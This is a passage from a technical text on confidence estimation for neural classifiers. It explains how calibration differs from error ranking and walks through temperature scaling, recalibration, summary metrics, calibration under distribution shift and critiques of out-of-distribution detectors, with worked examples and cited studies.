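The retinal-scan network in the previous section had consistency scores far above its accuracy, but that gap does not show whether the scores rank the scans well. Scores can have accurate values without a useful order, and vice versa.

### Two equally accurate networks

Suppose two networks are each right on 80% of inputs. The first gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.5 because right and wrong predictions have the same confidence. The second gives 0.99 to every right prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a user who accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.985 never accepts an error. But its average confidence is 0.988, so its ECE is 0.188 if both confidence values fall in the same bin.

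Developers can fix the overconfident network using held-out data. They would find that its predictions at 0.99 are always right and those at 0.98 always wrong, so they could replace the two values with 1 and 0. They can't fix the constant network this way, because any function of 0.8 gives all its predictions the same new value.

The correction also has to be flexible enough. In a two-class task, temperature scaling cannot lower the confidence of a predicted class below 0.5. For the overconfident network, the best temperature is about 2.9, which gives right predictions a confidence of 0.83 and wrong ones a confidence of 0.79.

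### What the Brier score adds together

An earlier section split the Brier score into calibration loss, grouping loss and uncertainty that no use of the input could remove. Another split separates calibration from the ability to tell predictions apart:

Brier score = calibration loss − resolution + base uncertainty

Calibration loss is the average of (S − C)², where S is the stated confidence and C is the accuracy among predictions with that confidence. Resolution is the average of (C − a)², where a is the network's overall accuracy. It is high when stated confidence sorts predictions into groups with very different accuracies. Base uncertainty is a(1 − a), which is 0.16 for both networks.

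| Network | AUROC | Calibration loss | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0.192 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.192 |
| Overconfident, after recalibration | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Before recalibration, the constant network has the better Brier score, although only the overconfident network's scores let a user avoid errors. Recalibration removes the calibration loss but cannot add resolution. For a given classifier, resolution and grouping loss have a fixed sum, so a score with more resolution has less grouping loss.

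High resolution does not guarantee a useful ranking. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score can separate right predictions from wrong ones well and still give the wrong ones higher confidence. If the overconfident network gave 0.98 to right predictions and 0.99 to wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.16, but its AUROC would be 0.

A network can be well calibrated and still detect its errors poorly, because ordinary calibration is an average over large groups of inputs. Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that ranking predictions by maximum softmax probability (MSP) would be optimal if the network's probabilities were correct for every input. Multicalibration, which requires correct probabilities within many subgroups, comes close to this condition. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant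 Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe a result that links strong multicalibration to a network's ability to predict its own errors. If a second model, such as ConfidNet, detects the network's errors better than the network's own confidence does, the network is still miscalibrated on some subgroup.

### Temperature scaling can change the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but with three or more classes it can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP). It preserves the order of MSPs when there are only two classes. Researchers often treat it as a correction that can never reorder predictions. For example, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* lists it as a form of monotone calibration, which changes the values of scores but not their order.

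| Logits | Logit margin | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, −10 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.511 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.527 | 0.427 |

The input with logits 0.8, 0 and 0 ranks higher at T = 1 but lower at T = 2. Raising the temperature brings its probabilities closer to an even split among three classes, so its MSP falls toward 1/3. The other input has only two plausible classes, because a logit of −10 is still negligible when halved, so its MSP cannot fall far below 1/2. Both logit margins halve, so their order stays the same. At very low temperatures, the runner-up has nearly all the remaining probability after the top class, so ranking by MSP approaches ranking by margin.

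The reordering can improve or worsen error detection. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, tested 484 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling raised the AUROC for most but lowered it for some. The classifiers that improved tended to have fitted temperatures below 1, which raise confidence.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling can reorder predictions, but only to a limited extent. They measure how far a score falls short of an ideal ranking, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. For a network that is right 80% of the time, an ideal ranking gives 100% accuracy up to 80% coverage and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 89% at 90% coverage. With three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left this shortfall largely unchanged. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall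 most.

### Repairing a confidence score

The temperature that calibrates a network best may not give the best ranking of its predictions. Cattelan and Silva therefore chose the temperature that gave the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) on held-out data. They tested the resulting confidence score and others on 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. Their normalized AURC is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one. The table shows two of the classifiers.

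| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest logit after normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The normalization in the last row subtracts the mean logit m and divides by a measure of the logits' overall size:

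score = (largest logit − m) / (sum over classes of |logit − m|^p)^(1/p)

Developers choose p on held-out data. A large p reduces the influence of the many classes whose logits are close to the mean. The cat photograph's logits of 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0 have a mean of 1.875, so the largest logit is 2.125 above the mean. With p = 4, the norm of the centered logits is 2.41, and the score is 2.125/2.41 = 0.88. Doubling every logit would leave the score at 0.88.

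EfficientNet-V2-XL is an accurate classifier, but its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is unusually poor at separating correct predictions from errors. With the MSP, the error rate among accepted predictions never fell below 5%, however few were accepted. After a simple correction to the score, the error rate was 2% with 55.3% of predictions accepted. VGG16 gained nothing from the correction because its MSP was already as good as any alternative tested.

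Cattelan and Silva found worthwhile gains for 58 of the 84 classifiers. The normalized score came close to its best performance with fewer than 500 labelled images. After tuning, the trade-off between error rate and coverage depended almost entirely on a classifier's accuracy, so the poor rankings had come mostly from how developers converted the logits into confidence scores.

The classifiers that gained from the normalization tended to be underconfident. One form of underconfidence gives too much probability to the least likely classes, which lowers the MSP but does not affect the logit margin. Cattelan and Silva suspected that training techniques such as label smoothing and mixup caused the underconfidence, but had not confirmed it. When they applied the normalization before softmax, so that the score was still a probability, calibration did not improve significantly and sometimes got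 worse.

### Better calibration, worse separation

Label smoothing trains a network to give the true class slightly less than full probability, and mixup trains it on blends of two images with blended labels. Both can improve calibration. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also help to detect errors. They trained four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times for each method. The table gives their results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. It also includes focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, and the researchers' own method, in the last row.

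| Training method | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Errors accepted along with 95% of right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.041 | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 0.030 | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | – | 0.819 | 0.0245 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 0.016 | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 45.9% |
| Flat minima | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.0056 | 39.5% |

Label smoothing also lowered the ECE, but the AUROC fell by 0.09. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that these methods lower the confidence of nearly all predictions, including the correct ones. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but erases differences in confidence between easy and hard inputs. With mixup and label smoothing, the ECE improved over all predictions but worsened among the correct ones, whose confidence then overlapped more with that of the errors.

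The harm varied by method and threshold. Focal loss barely changed the AUROC here, and mixup improved the AURC of three of the four networks on CIFAR-100. The table's last column shows that, at a threshold low enough to accept 95% of correct predictions, label smoothing led to about as many accepted errors as ordinary training. Its lower AUROC must therefore come from stricter thresholds, so it harms users most when they accept only the most confident predictions.

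Temperature scaling did not help these networks either. In the 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues report that fitting the temperature on held-out images lowered the 110-layer network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.892. Even choosing the temperature with the test labels raised it only to 0.909. The direction of the correction may explain why Galil and colleagues found gains instead. An overconfident network needs a temperature above 1, which makes the MSP less like the logit margin, whereas an underconfident network needs one below 1, which makes it more like the margin.

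Calibration and error detection can improve together. The flat-minima method in the table improved both by seeking parameters where small changes raise the loss only slightly. It averages the network's parameters over several points in training, and it trains the network to keep its loss low even after a small, deliberately harmful change to the parameters. The researchers reasoned that correct predictions would then have larger margins and be easier to tell from errors. The method also counters a problem they saw in ordinary training, where the AUROC fell in the last phases while accuracy was still rising.

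The 2024 study also tested how well scores designed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs detect errors. On CIFAR-100, the MSP of the 110-layer network detected errors with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.777 for the largest logit and 0.768 for the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Outlier exposure, which trains the network with additional images from other sources, reached 0.838.

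These scores do worse because the two tasks require rejecting different inputs. The best rule for detecting errors rejects an input when its most probable class is not probable enough, while the best rule for detecting OOD inputs compares how common the input is in the training source with how common it is elsewhere. A typical photograph that could show either a cat or a dog should fail the error test but pass the OOD test. A strange object that lies far on the cat side of the boundary may have a high MSP but should fail the OOD test.

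### Evidence that calibration can help

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, reply that suitable calibration can improve error detection in some tasks. They argue that common methods target overconfidence and can make underconfident networks worse. Their method measures whether a network is overconfident or underconfident about each class and adjusts the temperature for that class. On ImageNet, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one EfficientNet only from 14.5% to 14.4%, while the class-specific version lowered it to 1.4%. They also report better error detection, measured by risk-coverage curves.

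This does not contradict the argument about ranking, because class-specific temperatures can reorder predictions much more freely than a single temperature. They divide competing logits by different numbers, so they can also change the predicted class. But Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which other class-specific corrections, and histogram binning, consistently lowered the AUROC.

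Calibration can also help find training examples with wrong labels, a related task. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating the classifier used for detection led to better final classifiers after the data was cleaned. The benefit was larger when the labels used for calibration were clean, but it remained when some were wrong.

Good calibration and good ranking often go together across models, but not reliably enough to infer one from the other. Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.5 between AUROC and ECE, so networks with better rankings tended to have lower calibration error. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 networks of another design, XCiT, so the XCiT networks that ranked errors better were usually worse calibrated. *Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined models that predict which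 parts of a program contain faults. Better predictive performance tended to accompany lower calibration error, but many high-performing runs were badly calibrated.

### Turning an indicator into a probability

Developers who have a good ranking can add calibrated values afterwards. They need held-out predictions, each with its indicator score and a record of whether it was right. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b:

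probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

They choose the a and b that minimize the average negative log-likelihood on the held-out predictions. Suppose the indicator is the logit margin and the fit gives a = 1.2 and b = −0.5. A margin of 1.5 then becomes 0.79, and a margin of 0.2 becomes 0.44. As long as a is positive, the order of the predictions stays the same.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It starts with 1 for each right prediction and 0 for each wrong one, in order of score. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value falls. The ten invented predictions in the first section give these results:

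| Scores | Right predictions | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.58, 0.66 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.74, 0.80, 0.88, 0.91, 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.97, 0.99 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, but it can give them the same confidence, and a user then has no reason to accept one before the other. The AUROC for the ten predictions rises from 0.71 to 0.83 because these ties happen to remove several wrong orderings. The ties come from fitting the same ten outcomes, so the gain might not appear on new data. The fitted values of 0 and 1 are also based on only one and two predictions, respectively. Platt scaling needs fewer examples but can fit badly if the true relationship between confidence and accuracy isn't sigmoid-shaped. Both methods need enough errors as well as enough examples, and a network that is right 97% of the time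 makes only about 30 errors on 1,000 held-out inputs.

Users can use a probability to decide whether to accept a prediction or refer the case to a person. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, a prediction is worth accepting when its probability of being right is above 0.9, which corresponds to a margin above 2.25 on the Platt curve above. Users can also estimate how many errors to expect. For example, 100 accepted predictions with an average probability of 0.95 should include about 5 errors.

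Converting an indicator to a probability cannot make it better at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. Platt scaling with a positive a leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, and the new probability is still an average over all predictions with the same score. Two indicators converted separately could therefore assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the same prediction, and both could be calibrated. A later section covers fitting several scores together.

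The conversion also depends on new inputs resembling the held-out ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a related method on models that control robots. The method applies a detector to the model's internal activations and uses held-out runs to set an alarm threshold that limits false alarms. It also gives a lower bound on the probability that an alarm signals a real failure. These guarantees do not extend to tasks absent from the calibration data, where only experiments can show whether the limits hold.

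### Flaws in the summary metrics

Whether one confidence score beats another can depend on how researchers summarize the risk-coverage curve. Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a summary metric. It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking, and improve whenever either improves while the other stays the same. Its penalty for a badly ranked error should be proportional to how far the error is out of place. It should also work with any confidence score and any measure of error. None of the existing metrics they examined met all five requirements.

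AUROC does not measure accuracy, and the Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration. Recalibrating the overconfident network cuts its Brier score from 0.192 to 0, although a user can accept exactly the same predictions as before. The Brier score also cannot evaluate a score that is not a probability, such as the logit margin.

AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors, as the first section explained. Traub and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, this gave a network using Monte Carlo dropout a better AURC score than one trained with an extra output for declining to answer, even though the latter had higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few very confident errors, out of 446 in total, accounted for much of the difference. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC can penalize a classifier for mistakes in the test data.

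The normalized AURC that Cattelan and Silva use has the same weighting problem, because it only shifts and rescales AURC. But they found the same pattern when they measured how many predictions a classifier could accept while meeting a required accuracy, so their main conclusion does not depend on normalized AURC.

The alternative that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), has a simple formula:

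AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

This is half the probability that, of two random predictions, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. It is 0.10 for the constant network and 0.02 for the overconfident one. Recalibration does not change it if the confidence ranking stays the same.

A model with a better AUGRC can still be the worse choice for a particular user. Galil and colleagues compare two imaginary models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, and assigns 0.6 to its correct predictions and 0.4 to its wrong ones. The first model has the better (lower) score on both AURC (0.05 against 0.23) and AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18). But at 40% coverage, the first model has a 5% error rate, while an investor using the second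 could act only on the predictions at 0.6 and make no mistakes.

Real scores can show smaller conflicts of this kind. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two scores for detecting regions that a network had mislabelled in street scenes. One had the higher AUROC (0.842 against 0.838) but left a slightly higher failure rate (24.7% against 24.5%) when each score kept 90% of the regions in every image. The two measures also weight regions differently, because the AUROC pools all regions while the failure rate gives each image equal weight. For a specific application, Traub and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate at the threshold or coverage that the system will use.

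## Inputs unlike the training data

A temperature or threshold fitted on held-out data works only while new inputs resemble those data. They can stop resembling them in two ways.

In covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data, but its correct label is still one the network was trained to predict. For example, a network trained on sharp photographs of cats, dogs, foxes and rabbits might receive blurred photographs of the same animals. The network can still be right, so calibration keeps its usual meaning, and developers can measure it by labelling some of the blurred photographs.

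An input may also belong to none of the network's classes, as when a network trained to recognize four other kinds of animal is given a photograph of a horse. Every answer is then wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be 0. Softmax cannot produce that value, because the largest of four probabilities that sum to 1 is at least 0.25. If horses make up 10% of the inputs and receive an average confidence of 0.6, they add 0.06 to the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy. Developers rarely know in advance how common such inputs will be, so they usually test whether a score is lower for horses than for the familiar animals.

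### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common type of network, confidence eventually rises towards 1 as inputs move further from the training data in almost any direction, though one might expect it to fall.

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a ray away from the origin. Each sum in the first layer has the form α(w·x) + b, where w holds the unit's weights and b is its constant. This is a straight line in α, so it crosses zero at most once. Beyond the last crossing, the first layer's outputs are all straight lines in α. The sums in the second layer are then straight lines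 too, and each can cross zero only once more. The same argument applies to every later layer, so beyond some distance no unit switches on or off again, and each logit is a straight line:

logit of class k = slope of k × α + constant of k

The gap between two logits then changes at a constant rate, equal to the difference between their slopes. The logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by an amount that grows without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 1. This fails only in directions where the two largest slopes are equal. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions, which makes such directions vanishingly rare.

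Suppose the cat logit rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the dog logit by 0.1, with equal constants and no other classes. At a distance of 10, the margin between the logits is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At 50, the margin is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. A temperature of 2 halves both margins and lowers the confidences to 0.73 and 0.993, but at a distance of 100 the confidence is again 0.99995. Any fixed temperature only changes the distance at which the confidence gets close to 1, because it divides a margin that grows without limit by a constant.

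The theorem covers ReLU networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It does not cover transformers, whose attention and normalization steps are not piecewise linear. It also does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. The theorem shows that neither training nor the softmax function guarantees low confidence on inputs unlike the training data, but confidence on real images has to be measured.

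In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink to zero with distance from the training examples, so the class probabilities become equal far from those examples. Scores that measure similarity to known examples, such as RED's variance, can also flag distant inputs when the softmax output does not.

Hein and colleagues propose training image networks on batches that are half noise images, for which the network learns to give every class equal probability. With plain noise, the network stayed confident on images very close to the noise it was trained on, so they search around each noise image for the version that makes the network most confident and train on that. This lowered confidence on both noise and unrelated photographs, while test error on the original task stayed similar.

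### How calibration decays under covariate shift

In an earlier example, a two-class network had a margin of 3 on every held-out prediction and an accuracy of 80%. The best temperature was 2.16. Suppose blurring the images lowers the accuracy to 60% but reduces the margins only to 2.5. With the same temperature, the confidence is 0.76, which is 0.16 higher than the accuracy. The right temperature would now be 6.2, but finding it requires labelled blurred images.

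In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of how well uncertainty methods work under such shifts. They trained networks on images, text and advertising data, then made the test data progressively less like the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The table summarizes the expected calibration error (ECE) over the altered versions.

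| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted MSP | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on the original images and under mild distortion, but its ECE rose sharply under strong distortion. Distortion affected ensembles least, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

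The results on advertising data were less favourable to ensembles. The task was to predict whether a user would click on an advertisement, and Ovadia and colleagues simulated a change in the data by replacing some category values with random ones. Temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, although its Brier score was better than a single network's.

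They also tested inputs from unknown classes. Networks that had learned to recognize ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences received sequences from those ten and from 60 unknown kinds. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Current models under shift

Newer networks can become better calibrated as inputs move further from the training data. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA were underconfident on ImageNet, and also tested them on 97 shifted versions of it. As the distortions grew stronger, the ECE of these networks fell, while that of older networks rose. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

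The improvement comes from two errors that offset each other. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If harder images lower its accuracy to 76% but its confidence only to 72%, the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 4. If developers had first used temperature scaling to raise its confidence on the original images to 86%, and the harder images still lowered it by 5 points, its confidence would be 81%. That is 5 points too high, which is slightly worse than the 4-point gap without temperature scaling.

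Recalibration did worsen calibration in this way in some of the tests. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest distortion strength and by 0.034 at the highest. Hekler and colleagues also adapted the networks to a much smaller dataset of skin images, where ECE rose with shift for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training on vast numbers of similar images rather than from the networks' design.

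Artificial distortions may not represent the changes that deployed systems encounter. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. On both familiar and shifted images, classifiers adapted from foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single networks.

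The most effective correction for single networks came from Roschewitz and colleagues, who added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out set on which they fitted the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well, even for chest X-rays. Temperature scaling with the added textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. However, it sometimes made calibration on familiar images considerably worse, probably because images that the network cannot classify push the fitted temperature up, which lowers the network's confidence on all images.

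With ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse. For shifted images, calibrating each network before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. For familiar images, the reverse was often true. This fits the earlier point that an average of calibrated networks can be underconfident, which would offset some of the overconfidence that shift causes. Developers therefore often have to choose between accurate probabilities on familiar data and less overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

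Lowering confidence by a fixed amount on unfamiliar inputs can also fail, because two shifts may move confidence in opposite directions. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes tests of three networks that outline tumours in scans. Two were overconfident on one outside dataset and underconfident on another. In scans where they failed completely, their average confidence was 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to serve as a warning. The third, a transformer, had an average confidence of about 0.98 in its complete failures. On one dataset, it typically placed about a quarter of the predicted tumour volume outside the liver.

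### Near and far OOD inputs

The near OOD datasets in *OpenOOD* differ from the training data only in what the images show, while the far ones also differ obviously in style. For ImageNet, the later version of the benchmark uses two near datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far ones, which include nature photographs and surface textures (*Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2023).

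A detector can recognize many inputs far from the training data by their style alone. For inputs near the training data, it needs features that separate the new class from the known ones, and the network may never have learned them. For example, a network can distinguish cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

The distinction between near and far inputs leaves out known classes that look unfamiliar, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test. In it, the detector must accept corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected images of known classes while still rejecting unknown classes. Every method they tried performed much worse on this test. A detector whose score drops for anything unusual rejects a drawing of a dog as well as the horse, which is an unknown class, even when the network labels the drawing correctly.

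### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Suppose a network classifies 72 of 80 scans from a familiar machine correctly, and 15 of 20 scans from a new machine. A detector that perfectly identified scans from the new machine would reject all 20, including the 15 classified correctly. The user would still accept 8 errors among the remaining 80 predictions, or 10%, compared with 13% without a detector. A perfect error detector would reject all 13 wrong predictions and no correct ones.

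In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most papers on out-of-distribution detection say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but test whether a score recognizes inputs from another dataset. Such a test rewards a score for accepting familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues instead compared how well methods from several fields detect failures on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar variants of known classes and new classes.

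The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer, measured by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The rows use different tasks and mixtures of inputs, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test images | Kind of input | MSP | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Covariate shift | 0.069 | 0.083 |
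| Tissue slides from a new hospital | Covariate shift | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Wildlife photographs with new species | New class, near | 0.267 | 0.360 |
| CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 classifier | New class, near | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10 images given to a house-number classifier | New class, far | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The Mahalanobis score did worse on familiar and shifted images, had mixed results on near OOD inputs and did slightly better in this far OOD test. Across the whole study, no newer method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP), whether MSP came from one network or was averaged with Monte Carlo dropout. Scores designed for OOD detection had a clear advantage only on far OOD inputs. The earlier results for robustness quantification under shift don't change these conclusions, because they come from much simpler classifiers.

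Epistemic uncertainty did not work as theory suggests either. It should be high for new classes, where the model lacks knowledge, and therefore more useful there than aleatoric uncertainty. On the wildlife photographs with new species, however, a convolutional network's epistemic uncertainty had an AURC of 0.218, while its aleatoric uncertainty had a better AURC of 0.175.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the MSP worse at detecting errors. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a probability extremely close to 1 is stored as exactly 1. With two classes, this happens at logit margins above about 17. Many of an accurate network's predictions then tie, so the MSP cannot rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for errors from 0.859 to 0.949. The logit margin avoids the problem because it is computed without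 the softmax.

Studies of medical images reach similar conclusions. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine scores on six datasets without distribution shift and found that no advanced method consistently beat a softmax baseline. Methods that improved OOD detection or calibration did not necessarily detect more errors. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) tested scores under a range of shifts on four biomedical tasks and found that none reliably prevented undetected failures. Kalita and Singh cite a more recent benchmark of medical images under shift in which no score was best in every setting.

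Rankings of OOD detectors on everyday photographs may not help in choosing one for medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* compares 24 post-hoc methods on 14 medical datasets and reports that findings from large benchmarks of natural images do not carry over. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error when networks outline organs and tumours. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes scans from new sources that a network outlined well and familiar scans that it outlined badly.

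### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Jaeger and colleagues question whether users need to know that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors cannot establish this. A detector based on distances measures whether an input's internal features are unusual, and one based on softmax outputs measures whether the network is unsure which label to choose. Neither measurement reliably shows whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

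Distance-based detection fails when the network gives new inputs the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Softmax scores do not reliably separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the photographs are familiar. Li and colleagues found that softmax scores distinguished these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Scores can also be high for a new object that shares features with a known class. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

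A simple classifier trained on the networks' features, with labels showing which images were OOD, indicated how much a better detector could gain. A real detector has no such labels. Even for the largest model tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult dataset, and ordinary detectors did worse. Much of the remaining shortfall came from features irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the useful features for one OOD dataset were often the wrong ones for another.

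Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs requires knowing something about their source, not just how common an input is in the training data. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −3 and 3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so they get the same density score. But 3 is about 55 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the familiar one.

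Li and colleagues also find limits in the usual remedies. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but doesn't eliminate unknown classes, so in their test an uncertainty estimate became less useful for OOD detection as the data grew. Training with OOD images helped detect many new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for objects similar to its training examples. When those examples were cups and skyscrapers, the network recognized bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters, which resemble porcupines, one of its known classes.

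*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) argues that some apparent failures of out-of-distribution detectors come from faulty tests. In a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The test treated memos as out-of-distribution, but the training data for both the network and the detector included memos, so the detector correctly classified them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

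This reply is not a general defense of the detectors. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for the same fault, and the check flagged only one, which is difficult for other reasons. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained with OOD labels could usually separate the two kinds of input almost perfectly, but no detector without such labels matched it. Balachandran describes the work as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, whose argument these results support.

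A better defence of the scores is that users often want to avoid errors, and a low MSP is a useful warning of them whether or not the input is familiar. The criticism of the scores is most serious for confident predictions on new classes, which are always wrong. Li and colleagues recommend broad pre-training, which usually helps, and an "unknown" class where developers can collect representative examples. For mild covariate shift, they suggest making the classifier more accurate instead of rejecting the inputs. The next section covers MACS's performance on OOD images, and a later one covers double scoring, which gives OOD inputs and ordinary errors separate scores.

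### Catching confident failures

Even if the MSP is hard to replace, a second score might catch errors it misses. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) looked for one that catches confident errors on shifted images. They started from the observation that the MSP reduces a network's internal features to one number. For a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes to those features in all but one direction leave the MSP almost unchanged.

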